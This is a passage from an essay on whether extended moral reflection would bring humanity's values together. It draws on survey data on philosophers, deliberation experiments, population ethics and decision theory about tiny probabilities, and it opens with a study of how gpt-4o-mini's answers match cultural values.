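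Some evidence suggests that a model can fall short in this way even when people use their own language. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, 13 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Each question asks how justifiable something is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers asked each question ten times in every available language the surveys had used, averaged the answers, and compared them with what people in each country had said.

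The model's answers varied between languages, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, they clustered in the range typical of Western countries. Since Western publics are more accepting of these things, the model was probably more permissive than people elsewhere, though one passage in the paper reports the opposite. But it condemned bribery and tax cheating more harshly than people in most countries did. It was generally more tolerant of political violence, and its answers on that question differed more from country to country.

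Part of the uniformity comes from the method, because Vicario and colleagues calculated one set of answers per language. Egypt, Iraq and Morocco, where the surveys were entirely in Arabic, therefore could not differ much. Answering with a number from 1 to 10 is also very different from having a conversation, and newer models may behave differently.

Matching public opinion would not satisfy every believer. Many Italians accept divorce, so even a model that reproduced Italian opinion perfectly would contradict Catholic teaching on divorce. Someone who wants help reasoning as a Catholic needs a model that can interpret Catholic sources accurately, and a model can be fluent in Italian without doing this.

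### Liberal replies

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls replied to worries of this kind by arguing that a liberal society could ask citizens to share political principles without asking them to doubt their religion. In what he called an overlapping consensus, people support the same basic rights for different reasons. A Catholic may support religious freedom because faith has to be voluntary, and a utilitarian because persecution makes people miserable. Rawls thought citizens debating basic laws owe each other reasons that others could reasonably accept, but that this duty doesn't apply to discussions within their churches.

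Rawls's approach supports two of the three proposals, accurate information and treaties that expire, because Catholics, Muslims and utilitarians can all want them for their own reasons. It gives much less support to the third, a long reflection. Rawls hoped to keep the peace by leaving ultimate questions about the good life out of politics, and a long reflection would make humanity's future depend on answering them.

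The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought Rawls placed an unfair share of the burden on believers. In "Religion in the Public Sphere" (2006), he argued that citizens should be free to use religious language in public debate, and that only institutions such as courts and parliaments need to give their reasons in secular terms. He also argued that secular citizens should help translate religious ideas and be prepared to learn from them. One of his examples of such a translation is the belief that God made human beings in his image, which became the secular idea that everyone has equal dignity.

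Translating religious arguments into secular terms makes deliberation fairer, but believers may still object that something is lost. Secular terms can express equal dignity but not a duty to worship God. MacIntyre's followers can add that the supposedly common language is the language of liberalism, so religious people have to argue in terms foreign to them and liberals don't.

### Reflection from fixed starting points

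Alternatively, each tradition could reflect from starting points it refuses to give up. Rabbis would reason from the Torah and Muslim jurists from the Quran, perhaps with AI systems trained on their own texts, while utilitarians could question any premise. This would largely meet the objection from revelation, because revealed truths would not be up for revision. It would also meet much of MacIntyre's objection, provided nobody treated one tradition's methods as the standard for the rest. It would do less to satisfy Burke's followers, who worry about explicit argument even when people begin from the right premises. They would also want reforms to be slow and easy to reverse.

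Fixed starting points also keep mistakes from being corrected. If Aristotle had treated the need for slaves as beyond question, better reasoning could have made his slaveholding society more efficient without making it less cruel. Someone also has to decide what is fixed, and an official list would favor whoever wrote it. Catholics who disagree about the death penalty, for example, disagree partly about which teachings can change. Children and dissenters would have particular reason to worry, since they live under rules they did not choose.

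Many believers who want their own core beliefs exempt from moral reflection would not want the same exemption for everyone else. Christianity and Islam both seek converts, and converting usually requires a person to question their earlier beliefs. A missionary may therefore want atheists to be open to revising any of their beliefs, but an equally confident atheist can want the same of believers.

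## Whether reflection brings moral views together

A missionary and an atheist may each expect honest reflection to persuade the other. Writers on this topic call it convergence when reflection leads everyone to the same moral view, wherever they started. If that happened, the two would have less to argue about, and people who wanted the same future would have no reason to compete for control of it.

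Even if reflection brings everyone to the same view, people can still lose by their present values. Suppose that views A, B and C start with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the influence, as in the earlier model, and that reflection brings everyone to B. Everyone then gets what they have come to want, but by the values they hold today, the supporters of A and C have lost all their influence. If everyone instead converges on a view D that nobody holds yet, all three groups lose by their present values.

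### What would have to converge

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, published in August 2025, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how likely convergence is under reasonably good conditions, where nothing like an early lock-in prevents people from creating a great future if they want one. They look for convergence that is widespread, accurate and motivational, meaning that most people with power understand what makes a future good and want to bring it about. Agreement can be widespread but inaccurate, as it often was in slaveholding societies. Accurate beliefs also don't guarantee motivation, since many people today believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. Even so, a surprising number of people who read drafts thought that a global dictator would probably work out what is valuable and then pursue it.

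Moral anti-realists can also use the word "accurate" if they accept a translation that MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures*. Where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an anti-realist can think of the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. MacAskill calls a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. He and Moorhouse think that very few possible futures are this good, so people who converge on a nearly correct view may still miss most of the value.

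In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. Some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* led him to raise his estimate to close to 10 percent, and after studying them in more depth he settled on 5 to 10 percent. An expected value of 10 percent could mean a one in ten chance of an almost perfect future and otherwise a future worth almost nothing by comparison.

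He is more hopeful even though he and Moorhouse think widespread convergence is unlikely. They put more hope in a minority who find the right view and bargain with everyone else. The forecast also leaves much to gain from improving the futures in which humanity survives. If humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century and then achieves 10 percent of what is possible, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 2 percent of the best feasible value, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72 percent.

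### Why present agreement is weak evidence

People with very different moral views already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Many of their disputes are also about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they predict different consequences. These points alone do not show that humanity's moral views have nearly converged.

Health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any goal, so agreement on them is little evidence that people share the same goals. One person may think that only pleasure makes a life go well and another that satisfied desires do, yet both can vote for better hospitals. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such agreement to end once technology lets people pursue exactly what they value, since the future with the most pleasure would be very different from the one with the most satisfied desires.

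People also have reasons to conform. In the 19th century, the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy, and the US government put intense pressure on it to stop. In 1890, the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Agreement that began with a threat can be sincere by the time anyone measures it.

Another reason for doubt is that people have reflected so little. Two walkers who leave the same spot are still close together after 10 meters, whichever directions they chose. If their directions differ by 10 degrees, they are less than 2 meters apart at that point but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. On this picture, people hold similar moral views because they have not yet reflected enough to move far apart.

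The comparison with walkers assumes flat ground. Walkers who start far apart on the slopes of a valley will meet at the bottom if they keep heading downhill. If some moral arguments really are much better than others, they might similarly draw people together. Moral views that are close now could end up either together or far apart, so their present closeness is poor evidence of where reflection would lead.

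Moral progress so far is not much better evidence that reflection brings moral views together. Attitudes in many countries moved toward liberal and democratic values as the countries grew richer, but MacAskill and Moorhouse offer several explanations that give no reason to expect the trend to continue. Liberal values may have spread because of who industrialized first and who won the Second World War. They may suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case they could lose their advantage once AI does the work. Or countries may have adopted them to make trade easier and war less likely.

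Past progress also relied on people who could demand better treatment by persuading, striking and protesting. Humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't make such demands. Engineers could design digital minds that never complain, and people who might exist in the future can't object if they are never brought into existence.

What counts as progress depends on one's moral view. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people, so a total utilitarian may see the shift to smaller families as an enormous loss.

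### What better advice could change

Superintelligent advisers would probably remove some disagreement, because they could correct factual mistakes and errors of reasoning that people recognize once someone points them out. If most moral disputes rest on such mistakes, views could move much closer together without anyone changing their deepest values.

People's actions could also converge while their intuitions still differed. Someone who regards a million other careful thinkers as equally reliable has little reason to give their own hunch about population ethics special weight. If everyone reasoned this way, they might all act on the average opinion. That would help them cooperate, but it would require people to be far more modest than they are now and to agree on whose opinions to count.

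MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that many people won't want open-ended moral advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, then ask them how to carry out a program, not whether it is misguided. An environmentalist or a religious believer could likewise ask an AI to reason only from premises they already accept. Others may hear an argument in full and remain unmoved. For example, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspected that, after countless years of reflection, you would see no good reason to favor them over a stranger.

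Wealth might make people more generous, since most people can enjoy spending only so much on themselves. So far the effect looks weak. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income.

### If there are moral facts, and if there aren't

If moral realism is true, there are moral facts for careful thinkers to discover, so they are more likely to reach the same beliefs. But MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Torges, think these facts may seem alien to most people, who would then be less likely to act on them.

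Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people by their nature. If such beliefs do, people who suspect that the moral truth is demanding have a reason not to look for it, much as some people avoid lectures about charity. If they don't, a whole society could discover the moral truth without changing how it behaves.

If anti-realism is true, what is right for people is closer to what they already want, but they have less reason to converge. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another for you if you prefer it. Accurate convergence, for you, would then mean that everyone came to share your present preferences. Since people's present preferences differ, convergence can't be accurate for everyone at once. More sophisticated versions appeal to idealized values, so the question is whether different people's idealized values match.

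MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection brings moral views together because ethics contains many "free parameters", choices that neither facts nor logic settle. Two people who have both become classical utilitarians still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some that no human has ever had. People with other moral views face further choices, such as whether nature or knowledge has value apart from anyone's welfare, and how much of one good makes up for the loss of another.

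Even if reflection makes two people likely to agree on each question, they may be unlikely to agree on all of them. If any two people have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each of ten such questions after reflection, and the questions are independent, they have a 35 percent chance of agreeing on all ten. With a 70 percent chance on each, it is less than 3 percent. These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement, because someone's answer to one question often predicts their answers to others.

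The argument is also less worrying for people whose values are easy to satisfy, since they can disagree about a lot and all still be satisfied. MacAskill expects that if moral views did not converge, his own values after reflection would be closer to common sense and less concerned with the size of the universe. So anti-realism may make convergence both less likely and less important.

Many people hold a middle position, that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is less plausible than it looks. The preferences that humans share are too vague to single out one specific moral view, and anything strong enough to do so, such as a decisive argument, would probably sway other minds too.

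They recommend acting as if convergence is broad, even for people who doubt it. Suppose nobody converges, and a person with a billionth of the world's power multiplies it by a hundred. The future would still have only about a ten-millionth of the value it would have if that person controlled everything. If convergence is broad, the same person can probably do more good by helping everyone avoid catastrophe or make better decisions. This is sensible advice for ordinary people, but it doesn't make convergence any more likely. A head of government with a real chance of taking over the world also has much less reason to follow it and cooperate.

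### One mountain or several

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for optimism about moral agreement in *On What Matters* (2011). He tried to show that the best versions of Kantianism, contractualism and consequentialism, whose supporters usually see themselves as rivals, support the same principles. He concluded that the three schools had been climbing the same mountain on different sides. In his account, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws, and that nobody could reasonably reject.

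Some critics replied that Parfit had to change the theories considerably to make them agree, and that he left out others, including Aristotle's and any theory on which each act should produce the best results. Even if his argument succeeded, it would leave much of the present dispute unsettled. To know which principles would make things go best, people need to know which outcomes are better, so they would still have to choose between, for example, totalism and critical-level views. Parfit worked on population ethics for decades without finding a theory that satisfied him.

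Lukas Gloor uses the same image in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* to explain why the outcome is open. People who are unsure about realism see a wall of fog. If it clears, they may find a single mountain, meaning one moral theory that every careful thinker finds compelling, or several. Gloor expects several, because an idea like "doing good impartially" can be made precise in more than one defensible way. He compares this idea to athletic fitness, since a marathon runner and a sprinter will build different bodies even if both train hard and know everything about physiology.

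Someone who sees several defensible moral views may feel that choosing any of them would be arbitrary, in which case more reflection has no drawbacks. But someone who has already committed to one of them gives something up by reopening the question. Gloor thinks that if this person has seen the options correctly, the loss is real and at least as great as missing the one true morality would be. He still thinks almost nobody should be completely closed to new arguments, because nobody sees the options with full clarity.

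### Whether one person would converge

Even one person might not reach the same values each time they reflected. In "On the limits of idealized values" (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case like Torges's crystals. A version of himself with complete information and a brain as large as a galaxy wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons that the ordinary Carlsmith can't understand. A realist could ask whether this being has discovered a moral truth, but an anti-realist who defines value by idealized preferences has to decide instead whether this is the right idealized self to trust.

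It is difficult to decide how to reflect without reasoning in a circle. If Carlsmith relies on his present opinions about how to reflect, those opinions may conflict with each other or be mistaken. If he relies on the opinions he would have after reflecting, he first has to choose a way of reflecting, which is like insisting on using the best voting system to vote on which system is best. It doesn't help much if people who follow a procedure end up approving of it, because people who have been thoroughly brainwashed often approve of their brainwashing too.

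In a passage Gloor quotes, Carlsmith concludes that "you must actively create yourself" instead of waiting to learn what an ideal version of you would want. Gloor describes how many decisions this involves, even in a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser. A person has to choose whether to think alone or with friends, whose presence would affect the result, and whether to trust a copy of themselves that has new emotions. Even an adviser that tries to be neutral has to choose how to phrase things. The order of the person's reading may also matter, since people tend to become more attached to principles that fit everything they have learned so far.

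If these influences are strong, many people have no single set of idealized values, and convergence between people is even less likely, unless some of their possible endpoints overlap. If the influences mostly cancel out over time, they matter little. Philosophers can't tell which is right by reasoning alone, but there is some relevant evidence.

### What philosophers agree on

Professional philosophers have spent more time on moral arguments than most people have. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, 23 percent of those invited. To measure change, they compared philosophers from about 100 leading departments with a similar group from their 2009 survey. They also tracked people who answered both surveys. The table gives the percentage who chose only the answer shown.

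| Answer | Leading departments, 2009 | Leading departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology (some acts are wrong whatever their results) | 25.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 23.7 |
| Virtue ethics (good character comes first) | 18.2 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Other or no answer | 32.3 | 38.0 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Moral realism | 56.4 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
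| Moral anti-realism | 27.7 | 25.8 | 30.6 | 27.6 |

There is no sign of convergence on a moral theory. Among philosophers in the leading departments who chose exactly one of the three theories, two picked at random would have agreed about 34 percent of the time in both years, compared with 33 percent if the theories were equally popular. Part of the growth in the "other" category comes from the questionnaire, since the 2020 survey made it easier to endorse several answers, so not all of it can be read as movement toward a mixed view.

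Philosophers agree more on some practical questions. In the wider 2020 sample, 82 percent considered abortion in the first three months permissible and 75 percent rejected capital punishment. They were almost evenly divided on eating meat, with 48 percent in favor and 45 percent preferring a vegetarian or vegan diet. The agreement on abortion may come from shared arguments or from the similar backgrounds of people who become philosophers.

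Specialists don't necessarily move toward everyone else's opinion either. Among philosophers of religion, 78 percent of those who took a side believed in God, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. Believers may be drawn to the field, or studying it may persuade people. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The survey is good evidence that experts don't converge quickly on a moral theory, but weak evidence about what would happen after 1,000 years. The philosophers had eleven years of part-time work under pressure to publish, which is very different from centuries of reflection with better tools. Philosophers also advance their careers by defending distinctive positions. On the other hand, most of those surveyed worked in English and in the same analytic tradition, which should have made agreement easier.

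### Whether the order of arguments matters

Experiments show that the order in which philosophers consider moral cases can influence what they conclude, at least in the short run. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral puzzles in different orders. All three groups' judgments shifted by similar amounts. The order also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is a bigger problem than the shift in their judgments about the puzzles, because people use principles to decide new cases.

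In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effect of the order of the cases or of their wording. They tested wording with a well-known puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. People tend to prefer a program described as saving 200 of them to a gamble on saving everyone, but they tend to prefer the gamble when they read instead that 400 will die under the program. Philosophers were as susceptible as other academics. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed the effects of order.

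Bourget and Chalmers found a similar effect in their much larger sample. In one of their questions, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Among philosophers who gave a definite answer, 89 percent would divert the trolley if they saw that case first, but only 78 percent would if they had just considered the footbridge. (One table in the paper has these two figures the wrong way round, but a more detailed breakdown makes the direction clear.)

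So the order changed the answers of roughly one philosopher in nine. That is a large effect for something irrelevant, though most people's answers stayed the same. Effects this strong may be rare, because when Bourget and Chalmers checked all 9,900 ordered pairs of questions, only two passed a strict test, and one would be expected to pass by chance. A person with centuries to think could also consider the cases in every order and notice the effect. The experiments can't show whether small early differences fade or grow as people build on them.

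### Simulated reflection

Computer models can follow reflection to its end, but only by simplifying it drastically. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun built a model of reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. A simulated thinker starts with a set of commitments and adopts the theory that best balances simplicity against how well it accounts for them. It then revises the commitments to fit the theory better, while keeping them close to the original ones. It repeats both steps until nothing changes.

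In "Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?" (2023), Andreas Freivogel used the model to compare thinkers who started from different commitments. They agreed more at the end than at the beginning but did not all reach the same position. Even one starting point could lead to several endpoints, because the model breaks ties at random between options that meet its standards equally well.

This fits Gloor's picture of several mountains better than Parfit's picture of one. But the simulated thinkers choose from a small, fixed set of sentences and all accept the same logical connections between them. They never invent an argument or meet someone who persuades them. New arguments might bring real people closer together or open up new disputes. Still, the simulations show that two perfectly consistent thinkers can end up disagreeing without either having made a mistake.

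### What happens when groups deliberate

People usually reflect with other people, and two American experiments show how much it matters who those people are. In September 2019, James Fishkin, Larry Diamond and their colleagues brought a nationally representative sample of more than 500 registered voters together near Dallas for a long weekend called America in One Room. The participants read balanced briefing papers, talked in politically mixed groups with trained moderators and questioned experts from both sides. The researchers asked them about immigration, health care and other issues before and after the event, and asked the same questions of a control group that did not attend.

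Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. For instance, the share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from about 80 to 40 percent. Democrats became much less enthusiastic about some expensive social programs. Members of the two parties also came to dislike each other less.

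David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie got the opposite result in Colorado in 2005. They recruited about 60 people, liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs, and had them discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups of about six from the same city. After talking, members of each group agreed with one another more, but the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even when they gave their opinions privately.

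In both experiments, people who talked to each other grew more alike. The experiments differed in whom people talked to, and participants in Dallas also had briefing papers and moderators, which the Colorado groups did not. So if all of humanity deliberated together and reached a consensus, it might have found the strongest arguments, or people might have grown more alike just from talking to each other, as may have happened in Colorado. Traditions that reflect separately, each from its own fixed starting points, might end up further apart than they are today.

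Neither experiment lasted more than a few days, and both mostly concerned policies. A Republican can change their mind about immigration rules after learning some facts and keep the same values. So America in One Room is encouraging evidence that helping people learn and reason together reduces political conflict, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Catholics and utilitarians would come to value the same things.

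### What would settle it

A good test would compare groups that never speak to one another. Researchers would choose groups with very different values, give them the same arguments in different random orders, and let them reflect for years. They would ask about questions that stay open when everyone agrees on the facts, such as whether it is good to create happy people. If the groups moved steadily closer together, that would be strong evidence for convergence. If groups that started with nearly the same values drifted apart, that would be strong evidence that the path reflection takes determines the result.

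A small version, with a few dozen groups meeting regularly over several years, is possible now and would be more informative than another survey. A full version would probably need simulated people. Gloor imagines running copies of one person who each discover the same philosophers in a different order, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could let each of us run billions of such reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought. But by the time anyone could do this, humanity might already have made some of the decisions the results were supposed to inform.

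Agreement among simulated humans might still come from a bias that all humans share, so researchers would also want to include minds with very different origins. Researchers would have to check, too, whether people were willing to act on the conclusions. Even clear evidence of convergence would not reassure someone attached to their present values until they learned which view everyone had reached.

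## Whether long moral reasoning leads to extreme conclusions

Some people who doubt that everyone would converge on one moral view still think they know which views reflection would lead people toward. Much moral argument finds a principle behind one judgment and applies it to other cases. A theory with one simple rule, such as totalism, gives an answer in every case, however strange. Common sense, lists of duties and pluralist views have gaps and exceptions that a critic can attack one at a time. If these attacks usually succeed, reflection gradually gives systematic theories more influence, so a Kantian or a Confucian has reason to object to the reflection before it starts.

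"Extreme" has several meanings here. A conclusion can be far from common sense, such as the view that an insect's pain matters as much as a person's. A person can be a fanatic in the decision theorist's sense, giving up a guaranteed benefit for a minuscule chance of a gigantic one. A person can also be an ideological zealot, who is sure of being right, hates those who disagree and would use violence against them. A zealot may defend a completely traditional morality, and someone can accept fanatical gambles politely and with many doubts.

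### The repugnant conclusion

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described the "repugnant conclusion" that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Totalism implies this directly, because enough small amounts of welfare add up to more than any large amount. But people who have never accepted totalism can also reach it from a few plausible principles, as the philosopher Michael Huemer argued in "In Defence of Repugnance" (2008). The table shows three populations.

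| Population | Who exists | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion people at welfare 100 | 100 billion |
| B | The same 1 billion at 101, and 99 billion more at 1 | 200 billion |
| C | The same 100 billion people as in B, all at 3 | 300 billion |

B seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it has more total welfare and shares it equally. If C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A. If the extra people in B have welfare of 0.05 instead of 1, and there are enough of them, the same argument implies that a population whose members all have welfare of 0.1 is better than A.

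Each way of avoiding the conclusion has its own problem. People who care about average welfare can deny that B improves on A, since the average falls from 100 to 2. But their view implies that whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. A critical-level view with a threshold of 5 also rejects B, but it implies that adding one person at minus 1, who counts for minus 6, is better than adding ten people at 4, who together count for minus 10. Someone can also deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, but then they have to explain how to choose when every option is worse than some other option.

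The argument shows that people can't keep all the principles and also believe that A is better than C, but it doesn't show which belief to give up. Huemer accepts the repugnant conclusion, while many philosophers would rather reject a principle. Twenty-nine philosophers and economists jointly argued in 2021 that a theory can imply the repugnant conclusion and still be adequate. So reflection leads to the repugnant conclusion only if people trust general principles more than their judgments about particular cases. They have some reason to, because nobody can picture 100 billion lives, but people in a tradition that trains them to judge cases may well trust those judgments more.

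Duty-based views come under similar pressure when outcomes are uncertain. One such view holds that killing an innocent person is wrong however much good it would do. But even driving to a concert carries a tiny risk of killing someone, so the rule needs a threshold of acceptable risk, such as one in a million. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pointed out in 2006 that two acts can each fall below such a threshold while the pair exceeds it, so a person may do either one but not both. Someone who finds this intolerable may start weighing risks against benefits, as consequentialists do, while others may accept a slightly untidy rule.

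### A tiny chance of an enormous good

Expected-value reasoning multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. Suppose you can save 1,000 lives for certain, or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10 trillion. The gamble has an expected value of 10,000 lives, so it looks ten times better, though it will almost certainly save nobody. If you faced the same choice every day for 80 years and always gambled, you would give up about 29 million lives and have about a 1 in 34,000 chance of ever winning.

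The possibility of space settlement makes it easy to find actions with enormous potential benefits. Bostrom estimates that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^29 potential lives. If so, a one-in-10^20 chance of starting a second sooner would save a billion potential lives in expectation.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the claim that a gamble with any chance of success above zero is better than a certain, modest good if the prize is large enough. Wilkinson admits that this seems absurd, but he doesn't trust the intuition, because people handle small probabilities badly. In studies he cites, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the rate of false matches was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. Some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss.

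Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how a series of sensible choices can lead to a fanatical one. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability of getting them by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 swaps, you die that night holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

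To avoid this ending, one has to refuse a swap somewhere or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if it implies that the whole series is an improvement, and "timid" if it implies that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower probability of getting it.

### What it costs to refuse

The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value. If happy years can never be worth more than 100 in total and your ticket is for a prize worth 99.95, the next prize can be at most 0.05 percent better. That doesn't make up for a 0.1 percent drop in the chance of winning, so you keep the ticket you have.

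But with an upper limit on value, what we should do can again depend on distant lives, such as those of the ancient Egyptians. If extra happy lives add less and less value as the total grows, the same gamble may be good in a nearly empty universe and bad in a crowded one. People choosing between two charities would then need to know how many happy beings have ever lived in other galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas are even more doubtful about a limit on how bad things can get, since another year of misery seems to matter no less when there have already been many. People with suffering-focused views would presumably agree.

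Wilkinson has another argument against people who refuse fanatical gambles. Suppose someone would rather save one life for certain than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives. They might still give up something smaller, such as a cure for one headache, for a large enough prize at the same odds. In that case, multiplying everything at stake by the same amount reverses their choice, although the odds haven't changed. If they instead refuse to give up anything of value, there must be two almost identical probabilities such that a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one.

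Recklessness also has absurd consequences. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that nobody can create infinite value. These descendants can build a magnificent but finite utopia or keep researching how to create infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research and never stop, even as they grow surer that it will fail. A reflective process that ended this way would be a disaster for someone who wanted the utopia.

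Moral uncertainty makes the problem harder to avoid. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that value has a limit and 1 percent sure of totalism, and you weigh the theories by their probabilities on a common scale. Your low credence in totalism doesn't protect you from fanatical gambles, because a prize 100 times larger makes up for it. Beckstead and Thomas prove more generally that any credence in a reckless theory makes you reckless if you treat moral uncertainty with standard expected utility theory and prefer whatever some of your theories favor and none opposes.

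This is awkward for people who support reflection because they are morally uncertain. They can avoid the problem by acting on whichever theory they find most likely, but then they ignore the other theories they think might be true. Every option is unattractive, so careful reasoning doesn't force anyone to become a fanatic. But it does make fanaticism more defensible than it first appears, which may be enough to worry people with modest values.

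### Theories that split at the extremes

Even without tiny probabilities, theories that agree about ordinary life can recommend very different futures. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in "The Tails Coming Apart as a Metaphor for Life" (2018), which a commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* recommends. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. Alexander thinks moral theories are similar, and compares them to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track through the city and separate on the other side of the bay. The choice of line matters only to passengers who ride past the shared track.

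MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect moral views to stop agreeing once technology lets people pursue exactly what they value. Filling galaxies with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, is close to perfect if only pleasure matters, but may be almost worthless if knowledge or satisfied desires matter instead. Ordinary experience gives people practice only with cases where moral views mostly agree, so their intuitions about the extreme cases are mostly guesses.

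The arm-strength comparison supports only part of this. The person with the strongest arms still has an excellent grip, which suggests that the best future on one theory would be quite good on the others. The grimmer result requires someone to pursue a single aim so hard that they discard everything it leaves out. The commenter explains this danger by treating the conclusions of any reflective process as a rough measure of what people really care about, which is useful for small improvements but can go badly wrong when someone maximizes it. In the commenter's example, people launch probes that turn the whole universe into hedonium, and the probes convert those people too before they can realize that they never wanted this.

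### Whether reflective people answer like utilitarians

If reflection favors utilitarianism, experiments might show it. Psychologists usually test this with dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others, and they call accepting the harm the utilitarian answer. According to one influential theory, quick emotional reactions favor refusing, while slower reasoning favors saving the greater number.

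In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) had people answer trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem before considering moral dilemmas. This increased utilitarian answers. But the paper's entry in FORRT's database of replications lists two failed attempts to repeat the result, published in 2018 and 2023.

There is better evidence that people who like to reason tend to give utilitarian answers. *Reasoning supports utilitarian resolutions to moral dilemmas across diverse measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern across eight studies using questionnaires, tests and measurements of brain anatomy. Better reasoners did not seem to care less about harm. These are correlations, though, so they don't show that a person who reflected more would change their answers. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* also warns that researchers have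 cited the supportive studies selectively and that the results as a whole are much less consistent.

Some kinds of reflection may push the other way. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people who thought about the reasons for their choices gave more weight to moral rules. This didn't affect how much weight they gave to consequences, as Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*. Solving an arithmetic puzzle and justifying a decision are very different kinds of reflection, and a long reflection would presumably involve far more justifying of decisions.

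A utilitarian answer is also weak evidence of utilitarian beliefs. In the experiments in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, people thought it acceptable, but not required, to divert a runaway trolley toward one person to save several. They also rejected sacrificing one person to save one other, which a utilitarian would consider neither better nor worse than doing nothing. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* explains that some people accept the harm because they feel less concern for the victim, so the same answer can come from careful thought or from indifference.

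Professional philosophers, who reflect for much longer, don't seem to drift toward utilitarianism either, since consequentialism lost support among those whom Bourget and Chalmers surveyed twice. Overall, the evidence gives little reason to expect that reflection alone will turn people against duty-based views. It is less informative about what would happen if people had to write down goals for a superintelligence, where a theory with a clear formula may have a practical advantage.

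### Zeal that may survive reflection

Another worry is that reflection may fail to change ideological zealots, the people who most need it. David Althaus and colleagues examine this in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, where "fanaticism" means zeal, not the sense involving tiny probabilities. They define it by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Strong conviction alone does not meet this definition. Martin Luther King Jr., for example, held views that were radical for his time, but he remained open to evidence, built coalitions and rejected violence.

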